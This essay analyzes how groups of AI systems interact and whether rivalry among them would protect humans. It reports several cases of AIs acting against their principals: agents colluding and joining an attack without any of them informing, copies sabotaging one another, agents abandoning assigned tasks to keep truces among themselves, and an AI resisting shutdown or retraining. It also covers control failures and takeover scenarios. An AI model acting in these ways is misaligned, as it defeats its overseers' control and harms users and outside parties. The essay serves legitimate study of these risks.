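*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed a larger version of the experiment from 2025, which used five models from four developers. Each model chose the products with GPT-4's descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time, while people chose them only 36 percent of the time.

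Žatuchin found no clear sign that models favor their own writing in particular, a bias that might make models from rival developers strict critics of one another. Models chose their own text about two percentage points more often than otherwise expected, which could easily be chance. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points.

Models that grade answers may show more favoritism. Žatuchin cites Awuni and colleagues, who found that models gave other models from the same family an extra 3.4 to 8.4 points. But Yang and colleagues found that eight of 20 models favored their own answers and nine marked them down.

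A model can prefer an AI's writing without being loyal to that AI. Laurito and colleagues found that people also chose scientific papers with GPT-4's summaries 60 percent of the time, so some of the models' preference may be for better writing. The people were research assistants rather than ordinary customers, and all five models in the larger experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Žatuchin also runs a company that measures how AIs describe brands, and asks readers to bear that in mind. Still, if a person complained about an AI and the AI wrote a fluent defense, AI judges from several developers might all lean toward the AI because of its style rather than the merits of its case.

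### Copies that combine and copies that fight

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately coordinated instead, and about 700 joined an attack on an outside company, according to *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026). The agents came from one developer and had similar tasks, so the incident is much better evidence about how copies of an AI behave than about how rivals would. But it shows that AIs can combine against the wishes of the people running them without superintelligence or the elaborate proofs that game theorists study.

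The episode is also discouraging for plans that depend on one AI informing on the others. Basu reports that investigators found no agent that had alerted OpenAI, though the outside team examined only a narrow part of the episode. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so is about one in 170,000. So either each agent was extremely unlikely to report the others, or the same thing kept them all quiet. In both cases, adding more copies would not be a good way to produce an informer.

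However, copies of a model sometimes work against one another. Anthropic told three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. This supports Drexler's emphasis on opposing aims, since the copies shared an origin but had conflicting instructions.

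Newer models were better at making peace. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, but 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of these, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had assigned. This was a sensible way to end a pointless fight, and in many truces the agents asked a person to step in, but the losing agents also set aside their instructions to keep an agreement made among themselves. If more capable AIs are generally better at this, giving them conflicting goals as a check will work least well on the AIs that people most need to control. Anthropic doesn't find a simple trend, however, since its Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

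An honest AI would also have to persuade the others. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts all four knew favored the worse option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these private facts showed that the other option was better. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 percent. A panel of AI auditors could fail in the same way even if its members together had the decisive evidence and none of them was trying to deceive anyone.

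### How different rival AIs really are

Copies of a model can behave very similarly. Across 220 trials in Lee's experiment, Gemini always opened with a price of 3.00 and Claude with 2.50. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game, 18 gave their first version of the code the same name. Agents with different instructions and experiences would vary more, but a million agents running on five models may have only about five different sets of blind spots.

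Models from different developers are less alike, but they still have a lot in common. Most developers train a neural network to predict text and then reward it for answers that people approve of or that pass automatic tests. They use much of the same text, because there is only one public internet and a limited supply of good books and code. If a mistake or an odd idea is common in that text, every model may learn it.

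Developers also train models on other models' output. Some do this deliberately, because it is a cheap way to improve a weaker model. Others do it by accident, because AI-written text is now common on the web. Habits can therefore spread between the models of companies that never cooperate, as the Sydney personality did.

It is hard to say how similar the resulting models are. Žatuchin cites Wu and colleagues, who found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79 to 84 percent of their preferences for web page features when used as search tools. But Lee's four models behaved very differently when setting prices, even though their developers used broadly similar methods.

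Averaging the judgments of several AIs helps less when their errors are similar. If there are *n* AIs and the correlation between the errors of any two is *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent AIs. The table gives this number for two values of *ρ*.

| Number of AIs | Independent equivalent if *ρ* = 0.1 | Independent equivalent if *ρ* = 0.5 |
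|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If AIs' failures have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand AIs are no better than two independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation for the failures that matter most, such as missing another AI's deception. But unless it is very low, people would gain much more from one inspector with a different kind of training than from hundreds of similar ones. Such an inspector might be less capable, since developers all use similar methods because those methods work.

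### Harm without collusion, and rules for AI markets

AIs that behave alike can also cause trouble without cooperating. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents shared a computer system with limited capacity. Each repeatedly asked the system to run its own jobs, and in one run the system accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. If similar agents traded shares or managed electricity supplies, they might all react the same way at once and cause a crash without aiming to.

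For this reason, some researchers want both tests of each AI and rules for how AIs deal with one another. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that combine their skills. Developers could then test every agent separately, find each one harmless, and still miss what the group could do.

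In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade inside "sandbox economies," which are partly or completely closed off from the ordinary economy. Market rules would govern the agents' deals, auditors could check their actions, and agents would have reputations to protect. The paper suggests that high-risk industries might require developers to test agents in a sealed sandbox first, while other industries might not.

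Reputations would work only if agents had something like the registered identities that Brin proposes. The rules would also have to treat copies of a model as related, or the copies could vouch for one another. The pricing experiments give little reason to think that setting up a market of AIs would be enough to make it competitive. *Institutional AI* is more encouraging about active enforcement, at least for AIs that can't outwit the enforcer.

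A sandbox also protects less as it becomes more useful. Agents in a sealed sandbox can't harm anyone outside, but they can't serve customers either, and any opening that lets them earn money is a possible way out. *Virtual Agent Economies* points out that an economy of agents could also arise unplanned, with no barrier around it. Companies are already connecting their agents to one another, and competition gives them reasons to resist the new restrictions a sandbox would impose.

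### A superintelligence made of ordinary systems

An author at RAND, a nonprofit research institution, goes further than Tomašev and colleagues and argues that a superintelligence already exists, made up of millions of models, agents and applications that together can do things no single model can. The author attributes its power less to brilliance than to the advantages of software, which is easy to copy, works quickly and can store a great deal. On this view, rules for a few leading laboratories would miss much of it, including open-weight models.

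This is partly a question of definition. Companies and scientific communities also do things that no individual can, and Drexler calls human organizations superhuman. An AI takeover would require systems that have great combined ability and pursue a goal together. Millions of agents that work for different people and don't know about one another mostly can't pursue a goal together now.

Groups of AIs don't reliably outperform individuals either. In Anthropic's tests, groups of four made worse decisions than one agent with the same facts. Anthropic also had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as much computation and could choose where to search. In the parts of the code that both had searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. They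 found different flaws, with only 12 in common, so working as a group added something besides speed.

RAND's argument is more persuasive as a warning about what governments might overlook. A limit on training new models would not stop existing ones from becoming better at working together. In Anthropic's experiments with large groups of programming agents, older models either got in one another's way or kept to their own files. Only the newest, Sonnet 5, both shared its work widely and got most of it accepted. If such teams improve quickly, they could help drive an intelligence explosion before any single model crossed a treaty's threshold. Inspectors who counted chips or tested models one at a time could miss this. They would need to know which agents were working together and what they were telling one another, which colluding agents would have the most reason to hide.

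## Whether a balance among AIs would protect humans

People could lose everything even if no AI gets far enough ahead to defeat the others and the AIs remain rivals instead of merging or conspiring. A balance among AIs limits what they can take from one another, but people might be much weaker than any of them. Political scientists have a simple model of what a weak party can expect in this position.

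### What the weakest party can get

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides could have shared. Suppose two people are dividing $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Each would get $30 on average from fighting, so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than a fight.

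Suppose that people and AIs are dividing everything of value, that people would win a war with probability 0.1, and that each side would lose 0.05 of the total by fighting.

- People can expect 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 from war, so they will refuse any deal that gives them less.
- AIs can expect 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, so they will refuse any deal that gives people more than 0.15.

Both sides therefore prefer peace if people get between 5 and 15 percent of the total. The table shows how this range changes as people become weaker. The damage to people from war is always 5 percent of the total, and the last two columns give different amounts of damage for the AIs.

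| Chance that people would win | Least people would accept | Most AIs would give if war costs them 5% | Most AIs would give if war costs them 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 55% | 50.1% |
| 10% | 5% | 15% | 10.1% |
| 5% | 0 | 10% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 0 | 6% | 1.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 0.1% |

People with no chance of winning might still keep something, because AIs would give up a little to avoid the damage. But the model only identifies which deals are possible. If the AIs could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, they would offer the minimum people would accept, which is nothing in the last three rows.

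The last column may be the more realistic one. Fearon measures the losses from war relative to the value of what the winner gets, so an AI that wanted to use every star it could reach would care little about losing a few data centers. A tiny share of all those resources could be enough for people, but they live on Earth, where the AIs would also start.

A balance among AIs could help people by making an attack on them riskier for the attacker. An AI that used its weapons against people might become vulnerable to its rivals. If it expected to lose more to them than it could take from people, it would leave people alone even if they were helpless. This works only if the rivals would attack it rather than join it in attacking people.

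Fearon also assumes that the parties don't like to gamble and can divide what they are fighting over. He thinks this is true of most national leaders, who want to keep what they have, but it may not be true of an AI. If an AI's goal were to make certain that nobody could ever interfere with its work, controlling 85 percent of the world might be worth almost nothing to it.

### Why talks might fail

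Fearon explains why states sometimes fight even when a deal would be better for both sides. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies these explanations to AIs and concludes that war between AIs and people is fairly likely.

The two sides might disagree about who would win. Suppose war would cost each side 5 percent of the total. If people think their chance of winning is 30 percent, they will want at least 25 percent of the total. If the AIs think people's chance is only 10 percent, they will offer at most 15 percent. Whoever is right, some deal would be better for both than war, but they won't agree on it. Talks fail whenever people's estimate of their own chance is more than ten percentage points above the AIs' estimate of it, because ten points is the combined cost of the war.

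Goldstein expects large disagreements about who would win a war between AIs and people, because there has never been one to learn from and nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into a chance of victory. AIs would also have an odd mix of strengths and weaknesses, such as immunity to disease and a need for electricity. Many people might assume that AIs will always be obedient tools, and so see no reason to bargain with them.

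Talking might not clear this up. Fearon gives the example of Russia, which refused to compromise with Japan in 1903 because it thought Japan was too weak to attack. The Japanese knew more about their own army, but Russia had no reason to believe their boasts, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI that had found a flaw that let it shut down the power grid would have the same problem, because people would fix the flaw if the AI proved it could do this.

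Even two sides that agreed about everything might fight if one was growing stronger. Suppose people and AIs share the world's output for ten years, and the winner of a war would get all of it from then on. People have a 60 percent chance of winning a war this year, but only 10 percent in any later year. Each side again loses 5 percent of whatever is at stake if they fight.

- If people fight now, they can expect 55 percent of ten years' output, or 5.5 years' worth.
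- If they wait, the AIs could give them all of this year's output. But from next year the AIs would rather fight than give people more than 15 percent. People would get at most 1 + 9 × 0.15 = 2.35 years' worth.

So people do better by attacking now than by waiting. Both sides would prefer a permanent split of 60 percent for people and 40 percent for AIs, but the AIs can't stop their stronger future selves from breaking it. If the AIs expect people to attack, they have a reason to attack first or to hide how fast they are improving.

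Fearon regards this as the real logic of preventive war, and Powell (2006) also stresses the danger of large, rapid shifts in power. An intelligence explosion would be such a shift. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, so a treaty on AI development might help prevent a war as well as give researchers more time. It is hard to see what else humans and AIs could trade, because an AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would people who let an AI improve itself.

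Peace is harder to keep when attacking first gives an advantage. Suppose people would have a 15 percent chance of winning if they attacked first, but only 3 percent if the AIs did. People would then want at least 10 percent of the total to keep the peace, while the AIs would leave them at most 8 percent. Under any deal, at least one side would gain by attacking first, even though both sides would still prefer many deals to war. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states have often been this large. They might be larger in cyberspace.

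A war between humans and AIs might be hard to limit. Human enemies often spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. AIs might have none, and their data centers might be in human ones. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city to a group of AI computers that people would destroy if AIs destroyed that city.

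He limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power. People don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill, because the ants can do almost nothing to them. An intelligence explosion could take only a few years or months to carry AIs through the range of power where bargaining makes sense.

### Laws the strong need for themselves

People who are too weak to bargain might still be safe under laws that AIs keep for their own reasons. *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson 2009) compares a future full of AIs to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. A retiree with savings needs the locals to respect property, even if they don't share her values or want her labor. Hanson's hope that humans can retire comfortably therefore depends on AIs and people sharing the same law, whatever the AIs value.

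*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why such a law might hold. It treats law as an agreement among a very large group to side with anyone others try to rob or dominate. An AI that wanted to rob people would have to recruit AIs with more than half of the group's power, and any of them might report it. If the plan worked, everyone would learn that a majority can rob a minority, and each AI would have to worry about being in the next minority.

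This worry is more serious if people own a large share of everything. Suppose there are 20 equal AIs, and people own 5 percent. Each AI owns 4.75 percent. If the AIs robbed people and shared the proceeds equally, each would have 5 percent. The robbery isn't worth it for an AI if it adds more than five percentage points to that AI's chance of losing everything later. But if people own 90 percent, each AI starts with 0.5 percent and ends with 5. It should then join the robbery unless its chance of losing everything later is above 90 percent.

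So fear of being next protects a small minority much better than it protects people who own nearly everything, as humans would at the start of an intelligence explosion. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. Nobody could say exactly how the arrangement would end, but few people would expect the humans to obey the mice for long.

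Guive gives the more encouraging example of Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a civil war. Guive thinks they hold back mainly because nobody's property would be safe afterward and the economy would suffer. He points to Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation and seized farmers' crops after 1918, then retreated within a few years after the economy collapsed. But Alaskans also vote and have relatives in other states, so the example doesn't show whether the other states' fear of being next would be enough to protect them.

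AIs could also dispossess humans legally, by changing the law. Hanson concedes that immigrants in a democracy might vote to overturn laws that others depend on. A land tax would be enough to force people off their land. Suppose a family owns land worth $500,000 and pays an annual tax of 2 percent, or $10,000. If demand for data centers made the land a hundred times more valuable, the family would owe $1 million a year. It could sell, but would then have to find another home at the new prices. Since every AI would pay the same tax, none would have to fear that the tax had set a precedent for theft.

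### Making peace pay

Hanson's argument also requires AIs to have a place in the legal system, but at present they are property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein describe how this could lead to war. Suppose an AI shares 40 percent of its owner's goals, and the owner could replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The owner will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI, expecting this, has a strong reason to resist. Its resistance then gives governments a reason to help the owner. Threats of further punishment do little to deter the AI, since it already expects to be shut down or retrained.

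Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs a right not to be shut down without good reason would fail, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect the right as AIs became more powerful, and because it would benefit AIs roughly as much as it harmed people. They therefore prefer giving AIs contract and property rights, which companies already have.

One proposal is to use trade to discourage people and AIs from attacking each other. A contract promising not to destroy each other wouldn't work, because if one side broke it, nobody would be left to sue. But courts can enforce small trades, such as computing power in exchange for a treatment for cancer, and whichever side attacked would lose all future trades.

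Trade keeps the peace only if it is worth more to an AI than an attack. Suppose an AI could gain 50 points by attacking people, or 5 points a year by trading with them. If it expects to trade for 20 years, peace is worth 100 points and it gains more by not attacking. If it expects people to have nothing to sell after six years, peace is worth only 30 points and it gains more by attacking at once. Even an AI that expects 20 years of trade has a reason to attack once fewer than ten years are left, unless it has found another reason to keep the peace by then.

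Rights could have other benefits. If AIs could own property, courts could deter them with fines, and Salib and Goldstein think legal duties for AIs would have to rest on such rights. Guive adds that if AIs could keep their wages, companies would need to build AIs that chose to repay their training costs. He thinks this would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. But an AI can repay its debts without caring about anyone, so companies might get very good at building AIs that reliably repay them but are still indifferent to humans.

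Property would also make AIs more powerful. An AI that saved its wages could buy computers, run more copies of itself and improve its chance of winning a war. The rights that give it a reason for peace today could therefore help cause the shift in power that makes peace hard to keep. Salib and Goldstein say that these rights would not remove every risk of catastrophic war.

### Whether people could live on what they earned

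Trade can keep the peace only while people have something AIs want. Salib and Goldstein think people will have something to offer for longer than many others expect, partly because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a job if it gives up less than others by doing it, even if others do it better.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can solve 1,000 research problems or repair ten machines, and a person can solve one problem or repair one machine. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 100 solved problems for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person the solutions to 20 problems in exchange for each repair, both are better off than if they had worked alone.

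This is sound economics, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. An AI won't pay a person more for a repair than the cheapest alternative would cost. If a robot could do a day's repairs for $200, a person could earn up to $200 a day. If the robot's cost fell to $2, the person might still have a comparative advantage in repairs but earn too little to buy food. Horses could still pull carts after trucks became common, but fewer owners found it worthwhile to feed them.

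The number of AI workers can also grow much faster than the number of human workers. Whenever a new copy could earn more than it cost to run, somebody would have a reason to make one, and competition from these copies would push wages down. Shortages of chips or electricity could delay this for years, though during an explosion many AIs would be working to relieve them.

Some people might still earn money from work that customers value because a person does it, such as live music. But the customers would mostly be other people, since an indifferent AI would have no reason to prefer a human pianist. Such work could keep money moving among people, but it wouldn't help them buy land or energy from AIs.

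People who owned enough wouldn't need wages, and Guive thinks AIs would respect their property even after human labor became worthless. If he is right, the most important thing is for everyone to own something before wages collapse. If he is wrong, people would lose the protection of being useful, and their property rights wouldn't replace it.

### Rulers who no longer need people

People have also relied on their governments needing them. In September 2026, Dean Ball, whose team at OpenAI studies how free societies could adapt to AI, wrote that political power has always depended on the cooperation of many people. Rulers needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and workers to pay taxes. Autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centers could make all of them unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument about whole societies, but Ball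 is particularly concerned with the use of force.

In terms of Fearon's model, citizens have never needed a good chance of winning a war against their government to have bargaining power. They could harm a government that ignored them by striking, refusing to pay taxes or declining to shoot at a crowd. If machines did the work and the fighting, a strike would do the government very little harm.

A balance of power among states would not solve this problem. Two governments with equally strong AIs could deter each other while both neglected their own citizens. Elections might not solve it either, since, as Ball points out, people can lose power while they continue to vote.

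Countries that live on oil revenue are probably the closest thing to a test of how governments treat citizens whose taxes they don't need. Some of these governments take little notice of their citizens. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has saved much of the money in a public fund. This suggests that good institutions that are already strong can survive the loss of one reason for having them. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials, so nobody knows what would happen if a government needed neither.

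Ball wants a balance in which no small group can dominate the rest. He doesn't want to spread power as widely as possible, because then any malicious person might be able to harm millions. He also wants rules that trace an AI's most consequential actions to a responsible person or a human-controlled organization. He quotes James Madison's warning against trusting "parchment barriers", or written limits, to restrain power. His own rules would have the same weakness unless people kept some way to enforce them.

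### Weak parties that survived

Weak groups living among strong ones have had very different fates. The most common historical objection to Hanson is that European states signed treaties with one another while they divided up other people's land. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, they agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state took part. The law that Europeans needed among themselves did not protect African rulers.

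A balance of power hasn't reliably protected the weak, even within Europe. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland, each willing to let the others grow as long as it got a share. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British and French colonies. It had to give up a lot of territory, but it survived because the two empires preferred to keep an independent country between them. Whether rivalry protected the weaker country depended on whether the rivals wanted to divide it or keep it as a buffer.

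Guive thinks people often exaggerate how much conquerors took, and he gives several examples of his own. The table includes some of them alongside the others.

| Weak party | What happened | What probably made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1939–44 | Lost territory to the Soviet Union but stayed independent | It made conquest very expensive |
| Siam, 1890s | Lost territory but stayed independent | Two rivals wanted a buffer |
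| Indian royal houses under British rule | Some kept their lands until 1948 | The British found local rulers useful |
| Poland, 1772–95 | Disappeared as a state | Its neighbors could agree on shares |
| The Cherokee, 1830s | Lost their lands despite treaties | The government would not, or could not, hold back settlers |
| Tasmanians, 1800s | Lost their land, and most of them died | They could do the settlers little harm and had no place in their legal system |

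Finland shows how a weak country can gain by fighting a war it expects to lose. Fearon suggests that such a country may want a reputation for being hard to subdue. This works when the strong side has other uses for its army and the weak side has enough people left to rebuild. Both conditions might fail in a war with AIs.

Guive argues that breaking its promises to the Cherokee also hurt the United States, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers, and the wars that followed were costly. That may be right, but it didn't save the Cherokee. A strong party can act against its own long-term interests, or a few of its members can benefit while the rest bear the losses.

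We can't use these cases to estimate how likely people are to survive, since anyone can choose hopeful or gloomy ones. But they can help identify conditions that protected weak parties. Weak parties did better when attackers stood to lose a lot, when the strong needed their work or cooperation, and when both already lived under the same law. Guive thinks they did worst when they suddenly came into contact with a much more powerful society.

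An intelligence explosion could be a very sudden meeting of that kind. Guive says his proposal works better the more slowly AI develops, and he puts the chance of a software-driven explosion at only 5 to 10 percent. His optimism is therefore mostly about futures in which the explosion doesn't happen. Someone who thinks an explosion is likely could accept nearly everything he says about Alaska and India and still expect AIs to treat people more as the Tasmanians were treated.

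People could try to create some of the helpful conditions in advance. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that robbery is easiest to organize along an obvious dividing line. It therefore proposes many kinds of AIs, mixed groups of people and AIs, and one set of laws for everyone. This conflicts with Goldstein's idea of giving AIs their own territory. A clear border might help keep a war limited, but with one in place every AI would also know which side it was on.

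Most of these protections weaken as AIs improve, because AIs would have less to fear from people and less to buy from them. Concern for the weak does not depend on fear or trade. In the nineteenth century, the British navy spent decades suppressing the Atlantic slave trade, largely because British campaigners had come to think it was wrong. The Africans it freed had little to offer Britain in return. Sufficiently strong AIs that cared about people might similarly protect them without being paid or threatened. Suppose people alone had no chance in a war, but aligned AIs gave their side a 10 percent chance of winning. With the costs in the first example, people and their allies could again hold out for at least 5 percent of everything.
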